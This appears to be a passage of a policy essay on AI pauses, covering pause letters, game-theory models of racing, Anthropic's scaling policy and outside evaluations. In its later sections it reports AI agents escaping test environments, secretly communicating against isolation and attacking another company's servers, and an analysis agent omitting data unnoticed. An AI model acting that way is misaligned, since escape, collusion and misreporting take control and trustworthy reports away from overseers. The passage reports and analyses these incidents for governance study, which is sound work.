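The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is partly a claim about psychology, and researchers can test that part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

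As expected, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale in the two studies that used it. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. The result most favourable to the distraction claim came from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study, with 4,800 participants, found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which chance could easily explain. In all groups, people considered AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

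This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. It is almost no evidence about institutions, because a minister has to choose which danger goes on the agenda, while members of the public can easily worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

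Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the institutional version of the argument into four supposed effects of talk about extinction: it attracts hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect they ask whether it occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction for the rise in generative AI investment, which grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

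These examples refute the claim that extinction talk drives everything else out. They don't refute the more modest claim that present harms get less attention than they otherwise would, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about current systems might put money into removing biased material from training data, for instance, which may do little to prevent extinction. (One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not all disinterested.)

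Other evidence is mixed. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that other forums were better suited to the remaining issues. But the Ford Foundation granted Gebru's institute $1.1 million in August 2023, after both of that year's famous letters. The letters probably influenced some agendas, but there is little sign that they reduced funding for their critics.

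### What followed the 2023 letters

The six-month pause never happened. When the period ended in September 2023, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that companies acknowledged massive risks but would not say when or how they might slow down. Reiner believed that the letter had slowed them somewhat, though he admitted that nobody could know. Even six months without a larger model would not have proved him right, because Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI could have appeared to comply without changing its plans.

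Governments were more active. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among many other things, required developers to report very large training runs. Britain held its summit the following month, and both countries announced government AI safety institutes. Some of this resembled what the signatories had wanted. The Future of Life Institute stressed that its letter had included a warning and policy proposals, such as registering large concentrations of computing power and auditing powerful systems. *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) credited the letter with having "sparked a global debate".

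The summits and institutes came after the letters, but the letters may not have caused them. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. These products alarmed researchers and ministers, and could have prompted both the letter and the government response. In the same months, the heads of the leading companies were meeting ministers, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers.

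The timing counts against some of the larger claims for the letters. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The British government announced a taskforce on the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT in March 2023, earlier in the same month as the pause letter, and the taskforce later became its safety institute. When Lazar and colleagues replied to the extinction statement on the day of its release, they noted that Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk, so the statement cannot have introduced the idea there, although the pause letter might have.

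Ian Hogarth, an investor who signed the pause letter, became chair of the British taskforce that June, so there is at least one personal link between the two. But ministers may have chosen him for his knowledge of the industry or for a widely read newspaper essay he had written about the race to build "God-like AI".

Government papers from that spring would be the best place to look for evidence that the letter influenced policy. The case would be much stronger if drafts of the summit plan cited the letter, or if officials changed a plan soon after discussing it. It would be weaker if officials had already made the main decisions by 22 March. Researchers could also look for a provision that first appeared in the letter and later in a law, though registration and audits are poor candidates because many people had proposed them. It might also help to compare countries that had similar exposure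 to ChatGPT but much less coverage of the letter with those where coverage was heavier. Interviews with ministers would be less reliable, since politicians and campaigners both have reasons to claim credit for a policy.

On current evidence, the letters probably made it more respectable to discuss extinction in public and may have affected the timing or emphasis of policies that governments were already considering. I know of nothing that shows they created the institutes.

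### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The pause letter's signatories argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before. The best-known example is from molecular biology. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed that researchers could join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from tumour viruses.

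In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. As far as anyone knows, laboratories doing open research complied.

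About 140 participants met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and they kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience and further studies eased fears.

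Berg's committee made a specific request, although campaigners use this case as a precedent for a broad halt. A biologist could check whether a planned experiment was on the letter's list and, if it was, comply by doing a different one. Most research in the field could continue. By contrast, a laboratory could not meet the pause letter's demand without its rivals' cooperation.

The people who asked for a halt in 1974 would have to stop some of their own work. Cohen and Boyer signed, and Berg had already shelved a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the pause letter. Developers can stop some of their own work, as OpenAI did in 2026 after its agents escaped their test environment, but that is easier than accepting a halt that outsiders propose.

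Biologists also had little to lose by waiting. Most depended on public grants and on journals run by their peers, who could punish anyone who ignored the moratorium. Profits were still some way off. Stanford University applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In a 2008 *Nature* essay, Berg warned that scientists should address a field's dangers while public institutions still lead it, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated it. Companies have dominated frontier AI since well before 2023.

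The biologists had a plausible way to end their moratorium. They could weaken bacteria, test whether the bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and match the precautions to the experiment. AI researchers have no comparable method for showing that a much more capable system will remain under control. The pause letter's signatories wanted laboratories to use the six months to develop shared safety protocols, but had no particular reason to think six months would be enough.

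The biologists' moratorium in 1974 was easier because it involved a small number of actors, and AI shares that condition at least in part. Training the largest models requires enormous data centres that few organisations can afford, so a pause on it would also involve few actors. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that nobody could contain language models, because the know-how was widespread and some models already ran on a laptop. That is a strong argument against trying to recall small models, but a weaker one against pausing the training of the largest.

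These actors, however, are rivals with much more at stake, and some have government backing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. They consider how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how much harm a loss of control would do. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both sides.

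A simplified version of their model, with assumptions of my own, shows why trust matters. The states are evenly matched, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and catastrophe costs each of them C. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses is sure to get there first, but with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 2.3, so a state that trusts its rival to pause should then pause too. If the rival is racing, pausing is worth −0.15C, because the state loses the race and still bears the risk. Racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C if the overall risk stays the same, which is better whatever the value of C. Above that threshold of about 2.3, mutual pause and mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state believes the other is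 doing.

Roussel and colleagues call this situation the world of Trust. In other versions of their model, both states race because they fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, or a leader pauses while a laggard tries to catch up. The biologists of 1974 needed little trust by comparison, since a laboratory that kept its word while another cheated might lose only a publication. They also had no way to detect secret government work. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a covert programme to use the new biology for weapons, and the moratorium did not stop it.

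Open letters could still help if they led governments to take the harm from losing control of AI more seriously. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, cite the 2023 letters as evidence that this perceived harm is rising. But their model depends on what governments believe, and a long list of signatories is weak evidence of that. It isn't even very good evidence of what the signatories believe, since many of those who spoke to Struckman and Kupiec did not expect the catastrophe they had signed a letter about.

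## Pauses with and without conditions

An unconditional pause starts on a given date, whatever tests show about existing models. The 2023 pause letter asked for one. Under a conditional pause, developers stop only if a stated test result or event occurs. The 2025 superintelligence statement called for a ban that applies from the outset, until those who want to do the work show that it will be safe.

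Once a model meets the condition for a pause, a conditional pause works much like a ban, because the developer has to deal with the danger before continuing. The two differ most when tests are inconclusive. If testers fail to get dangerous help out of a model, the model may be harmless, or they may not have found the right approach. A conditional pause lets development continue after such a result, but a ban doesn't let it start on that evidence alone.

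### How a company makes a conditional promise

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar ones. Amodei hoped that the policy would press competitors into making the same promises and eventually inspire binding regulation, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. The original version, which the research centre GovAI describes in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worked roughly like this:

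1. The company describes a capability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving people with basic technical knowledge significant help in making a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models for that capability.
3. It specifies the safeguards that such a model needs, such as stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.
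4. If the safeguards aren't ready, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are.

The 2023 text described the last step rather indirectly, saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

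In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that the upcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing releases, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei held the model back for further tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that it was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Three months later, testers found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build such weapons, and Anthropic released it under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. These cases are evidence that the policy could affect a release under commercial pressure. But neither case tested the most expensive part of the promise, which is to withhold a model for a long time because a safeguard is missing.

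### The 2023 dispute

In the months after the pause letter, people who thought AI might cause a catastrophe disagreed about whether a pause should have conditions. The case for conditions had four main premises.

The first argument for a conditional pause was that conditions make agreement easier. Almost anyone, including people who saw nothing dangerous in GPT-4, can accept that nobody should build a system that looks very dangerous. A conditional pause also doesn't require developers to give up anything they are already doing. This is plausible, but as with the call for red lines, the agreement may last only until someone has to choose the threshold.

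Supporters also thought a later pause would be more useful. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study, and evidence of danger would make governments and companies willing to stop for longer. If developers stopped in 2023, chips and training methods would keep improving, so the first models after the pause might be a sudden large advance. One objection was that developers might not notice the danger in time. Supporters answered that the threshold could leave a wide margin. For example, developers might have to stop once a model could do some of the tasks needed to copy itself to other computers, well before it could do all of them reliably.

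This answer relies on a third premise, that tests can show when to stop. Critics pointed out that the company chose the threshold and ran the tests, and had a large financial interest in the result. Supporters accepted that a simple rule, such as a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4, would be easier to explain and harder to manipulate. But they did not expect the leading companies to manipulate the tests in the near term, because those companies seemed to care at least somewhat about safety.

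Finally, the promise had to still be in force when keeping it became expensive. Critics thought it might not be, because a company can change a policy it wrote itself.

Some supporters had argued for regulation rather than the voluntary commitments that companies adopted. The rules would require every developer to stop at the same threshold, as measured by fairly standard tests. Such a law would address most of the objections to companies judging themselves, but the tests could still miss dangerous capabilities. The critics' case was strongest against voluntary conditional promises, the only kind companies could make without waiting for a legislature.

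### Anthropic withdraws the pledge

Anthropic changed a smaller promise before it dropped the main one. In 2023 it committed to defining the ASL-4 safeguards by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's policy no longer contained that commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed tests for warning signs it had originally promised. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website, where few people would have seen it.

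On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new version avoided binding the company in advance.

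The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and outside reviews of those reports. An update in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures check how Anthropic describes its risks, but they are a much weaker check on what it does about them, because a reviewer's finding that a safeguard is inadequate does not oblige the company to stop.

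Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. The charge that Anthropic broke its word seems fair to me. The original policy allowed revisions, but people had understood the pause as the commitment that would hold under competitive pressure, and Anthropic cited competition as the reason for removing it.

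It's less clear that the conditions were to blame. A company could have withdrawn an unconditional promise just as easily, and would probably have done so sooner, since that promise would have started costing it money at once. Supporters can also cite GovAI, which credits policies like Anthropic's with providing a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, though the last was already in draft when those policies appeared. So the hope that voluntary promises would lead to regulation was partly fulfilled, although Anthropic withdrew its pledge before any general legal duty to pause had replaced it.

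### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the second half of the year, the two companies stopped or delayed some of their work anyway:

| When | Company | What it held back | Stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some frontier training | Stronger security after its agents broke into another company's systems | Two weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Security work after a model gained limited internet access | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
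| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | No end date announced |
| 30 November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Safeguards needed to catch up | No fixed date |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August, and *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (Kahn, 2026) gives the length of that pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the dates of the September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halted release. The main accounts for Anthropic are WPXI's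 *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Supporters of conditional pauses had predicted that developers would become more willing to stop as evidence of danger grew, and OpenAI's behaviour fits this. But OpenAI paused training after incidents in which models had escaped their restrictions, and a threshold is supposed to stop work before that happens. Anthropic's delay was not a response to an incident. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

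Outsiders could check very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see training begin in January. The author still believes the company postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. OpenAI described its repairs in more detail. It had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found before resuming. Separately, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to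 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

#### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, because a company that starts training its next model six weeks late may lose much of its lead, but its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the field loses far less time. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

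Anthropic also promised a shorter but recurring delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland's modelling suggests that keeping this rule in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models took AI to a far more advanced level, as he supposes they might, the waits would total 84 days. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify.

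It is hard to tell how much pausing hurts the companies. According to the summary in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". Amodei has said that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. According to the Tech Trenches post, index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. The rise does suggest that they didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

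Anthropic's remaining promise to stop is very broad. In his November essay, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The commitment is conditional, but it has no threshold or test, and the company alone decides whether the condition has been met.

### Two companies deciding whether to pause

Anthropic dropped its pledge on the grounds that pausing alone is a mistake. A small example with invented numbers shows when that is true and what could change it.

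Two equally capable companies each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, they keep their shares of a profitable market, and each gets 6. If both continue, they spend heavily to keep up with each other, and each gets 3. If only one continues, it takes most of the market and gets 9, while the other gets 1. Continuing also risks an accident that would hurt both companies, even if one had paused. For simplicity, the risk is the same whether one company continues or both do. The table subtracts the expected loss from this accident, which is either 1 or 4.

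| Choices | Expected loss of 1 | Expected loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 6 each | 6 each |
| One continues and the other pauses | 8 for the one that continues, 0 for the other | 5 for the one that continues, −3 for the other |
| Both continue | 2 each | −1 each |

When the expected loss is 1, each company does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival continues. Both therefore continue and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if they both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better communication won't solve it, because a company that was certain its rival would pause would still do better by continuing.

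When the expected loss is 4, the companies face the same problem of trust that Roussel and colleagues describe between states. Each should pause if it is sure the other will (6 against 5), and continue if the other continues (−1 against −3). With these numbers, a company should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

Anthropic's February argument was about a company that pauses alone, which does badly in both columns. Anthropic also claimed that a lone pause could make the world less safe because less careful developers would take the lead. That may be true if the rivals are less careful, but every developer has an interest in believing it.

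The example also helps separate the two parts of Amodei's view that a pause is "infeasible and undesirable". A pause might be infeasible because the companies, or the countries behind them, cannot reach the top row of the table, or undesirable because the top row is not the best outcome. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states would build AI first is a reason against pausing without them. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, would apply even if everyone paused.

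#### What inspections and laws would change

Suppose inspectors have an even chance of catching a company that secretly continues, early enough for its rival to resume and for both to end up in the bottom row. When the expected loss is 1, cheating on a rival that pauses is now worth 5, the average of 8 and 2. Pausing is worth 6, so a company that trusts its rival no longer has a reason to cheat. When the expected loss is 4, the confidence a company needs in its rival falls from two in three to one in five. Inspections help by reducing both the gain from cheating and the loss from pausing first. They don't guarantee a pause, because two companies that each expect the other to continue will still both continue.

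Inspections also affect the value of a developer's promise to pause if others do. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one that "never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism when nobody can check who has paused, or when one developer has no intention of joining. But a company facing the larger expected loss serves its own interest by promising to match a verified pause, and it risks little by doing so. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Talks between laboratories may need protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

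A law can do more than inspections because it changes a company's payoff even when its rival continues. In both columns, an expected penalty of more than 2 makes pausing the better choice whatever the other company does. If regulators caught only half of violators, the penalty would have to be more than 4. In a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen, Amodei argues that legislation is the only way to make sure every company complies. With these payoffs, he is right about companies the law can reach, provided the regulator can detect violations, but an American law would have little effect on a developer in China.

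The table in this example includes only the two companies' losses, but an accident could also do enormous harm to other people. A company might therefore behave as if the expected loss were 1 when the loss to society was hundreds of times greater. Liability for harm to others would bring the two figures closer together.

### When the players are states

The game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues is about countries, which no higher authority can fine for breaking a pause. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often assume that countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The paper's main contribution is to work out how bad losing control would have to be, compared with the value of winning safely, for that assumption to be false.

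A state should pause if its rival also pauses when the cost of losing control, C, is greater than

W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and should pause even if its rival races when C is greater than

sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Here P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, W is the advantage of winning over losing, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, which the paper sets at 0.85. B measures how much a state gains by racing against a rival that pauses. B shrinks as the technology becomes more uncertain, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the outcome.

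For two evenly matched states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything; a lone racer wins 82% of the time | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, but a safe loser keeps 30% of the prize | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything; a lone racer wins 68% of the time | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

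In the first row, a state will race if it thinks losing control would be about as bad as a safe win would be good. If it thinks losing control would be five times as bad as that, its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. At ten times, it should pause whatever its rival does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. The other rows show that a pause is easier to sustain when states fear coming second less or are less confident that racing will bring victory.

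The formulas also show how a lead changes the decision. Suppose that one state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, with the other assumptions as in the first row. The leader should pause once C is above about 1, even if the other state races. The state that is behind should keep racing until C is above 3.7, even if the leader has paused. A state with a large enough lead can therefore have a selfish reason to pause alone. The two-company example didn't show this because its companies were equal. But the leader's pause gives the other state a chance to catch up.

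These results depend on strong assumptions. Perhaps the most important is that a state that pauses and then wins faces no risk of catastrophe. In this model, pausing means slowing down to make the technology safe while still competing to build it. If a pause removed only part of the risk but slowed a state just as much, states would have less reason to choose it. The 15% risk from racing is also a judgement. The paper bases it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but those surveys did not include a question about a race between two states.

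The model also has only two countries. Each acts as a single decision-maker and chooses once, and both agree on how bad losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain. They suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make it easier, but have not modelled this. They acknowledge that a moratorium could be in every country's interest and still fail because nobody could verify it.

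The paper can't test Lifland's proposal for one country to act first, because its states each make a single choice and can't see and respond to what the other does. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The paper's thresholds suggest that this plan would be most vulnerable if the Chinese government feared losing control much less than it feared coming second, because it would then have reason to use the pause to catch up.

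## The expert as adviser: access in exchange for limits

Companies and countries can rely on each other's pauses only if somebody can check them, and most of the evidence is inside the developers: unreleased models, training records, logs of what agents did, and the knowledge of staff. Some experts get to see it by becoming advisers. They give a decision-maker evidence or options, usually in return for access, and they let the decision-maker influence what they may examine and publish.

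### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in policy. He compares them to ways of helping a visitor looking for somewhere to eat.

- A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, like someone who answers the visitor with facts about nutrition. An AI safety researcher plays this role when she publishes a method for reading a neural network's internal states and leaves others to decide what to do with it.
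- A science arbiter answers the decision-maker's factual questions without recommending a choice, as a hotel concierge might say which restaurants are open. An evaluator does this when a developer asks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, like someone who steers the visitor to one restaurant. People who signed the superintelligence statement were acting as advocates.
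- An honest broker of policy alternatives sets out the range of choices, like a guide to every restaurant in town. A committee would do this if it told a parliament what licensing, liability, audits and a pause would each achieve and cost.

Pielke doesn't rank these roles. He thinks arbiters are most useful when people share a goal and the facts are fairly certain. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive and only needs to know where it is heading. When people disagree about values and the science is unsettled, he wants experts to choose openly between advocacy and brokering. He warns against stealth advocacy, in which an expert presents a political preference as if science had settled the matter.

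An AI evaluator can engage in stealth advocacy without noticing. An evaluator who says "We could not get this model to help with a pathogen" is reporting a fact, but one who says "This model is safe enough to release" is also judging how much risk other people should bear.

The scheme fits badly when the adviser helped create the field's view of the risk. Pielke's arbiter answers other people's questions, but AI evaluators often help write the questions they answer. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral outside organisation should develop tests for dangerous abilities, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Four years later, METR investigated seven questions at OpenAI, six of which closely resembled questions in its earlier proposal (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning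 and collaboration*, 2026). The resemblance may just reflect expertise, since few people had thought as hard about the subject. But someone who doubts that loss of control is a serious risk can accept every fact METR reports and still think it asked the wrong questions.

The same people also play several roles. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which recommends no particular policies, but he signed the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for rigorous outside audits. At least five other contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* worked on that paper, and one of them, Girish Sastry, helped organise the employees' letter of July 2026. Playing several roles is not improper, because Pielke's roles describe what someone does on a given occasion, but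 readers need to know which role an expert is playing.

Pielke also wrote mainly about advice to governments, which answer to voters, whereas a developer that takes advice about its own model answers to investors. The evaluator may also need the developer's permission to report what it finds.

### How an outside evaluation works

An evaluation usually has six stages, and the evaluator depends on the company at each of them.

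1. The two sides agree on terms. They settle the questions, the dates, the rules on secrecy and who pays. The company can exclude a subject or decline to take part.
2. The company provides access. The evaluator may need unreleased models, versions without the usual filters, internal records, computing power and time with staff. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes, and had given outside assessors its o3 model early. An early version may differ from the one the public gets, so the evaluator relies on the company to explain any changes.
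3. The evaluator runs its tests. It needs enough time to try several approaches. It may also need to hide its questions from the company, which could otherwise train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an arrangement that does this. In a post about it, Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".
4. The company reviews the draft. It can correct mistakes and remove secrets, and the evaluator has to trust it not to remove embarrassing findings as well. The two are hard to separate, because details that a company regards as trade secrets may be the ones readers need to judge the risk, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.
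5. The evaluator publishes, if the terms allow it. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.
6. Somebody acts on the findings. The company can retrain the model, repair a safeguard or delay a release. Officials can use whatever reaches them. The evaluator itself can't stop a release, and may need further access to learn whether the company fixed the problem.

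Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale would be useful because "independently tested" can currently describe both a week of sending prompts to a model and months inside a developer's offices.

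### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They originally had two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, partly to fill gaps the researchers had found in the evidence.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a much broader set of 1,196. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

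Their main finding was that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge what they could not establish. OpenAI set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded related behaviour during training since May and a later compromise of the company's own systems. The agreed questions also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned repairs were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. The report therefore explains much about the incident but does not show whether OpenAI had become any safer.

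The three investigators also had more material than they could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and one omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, which nobody noticed for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but were not confident that they would have caught it. These weaknesses matter most for the report's account of why the agents in the attack acted as they did. The main finding is more secure because it rests largely on those agents' messages, though OpenAI supplied these too.

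The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what METR had already said a thorough investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, investigators got most of the transcripts and some interviews. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and the training data was outside the investigation's scope.

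The investigators could publish a general description of the terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had over a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a description of it that they accepted, and they wrote that it had not.

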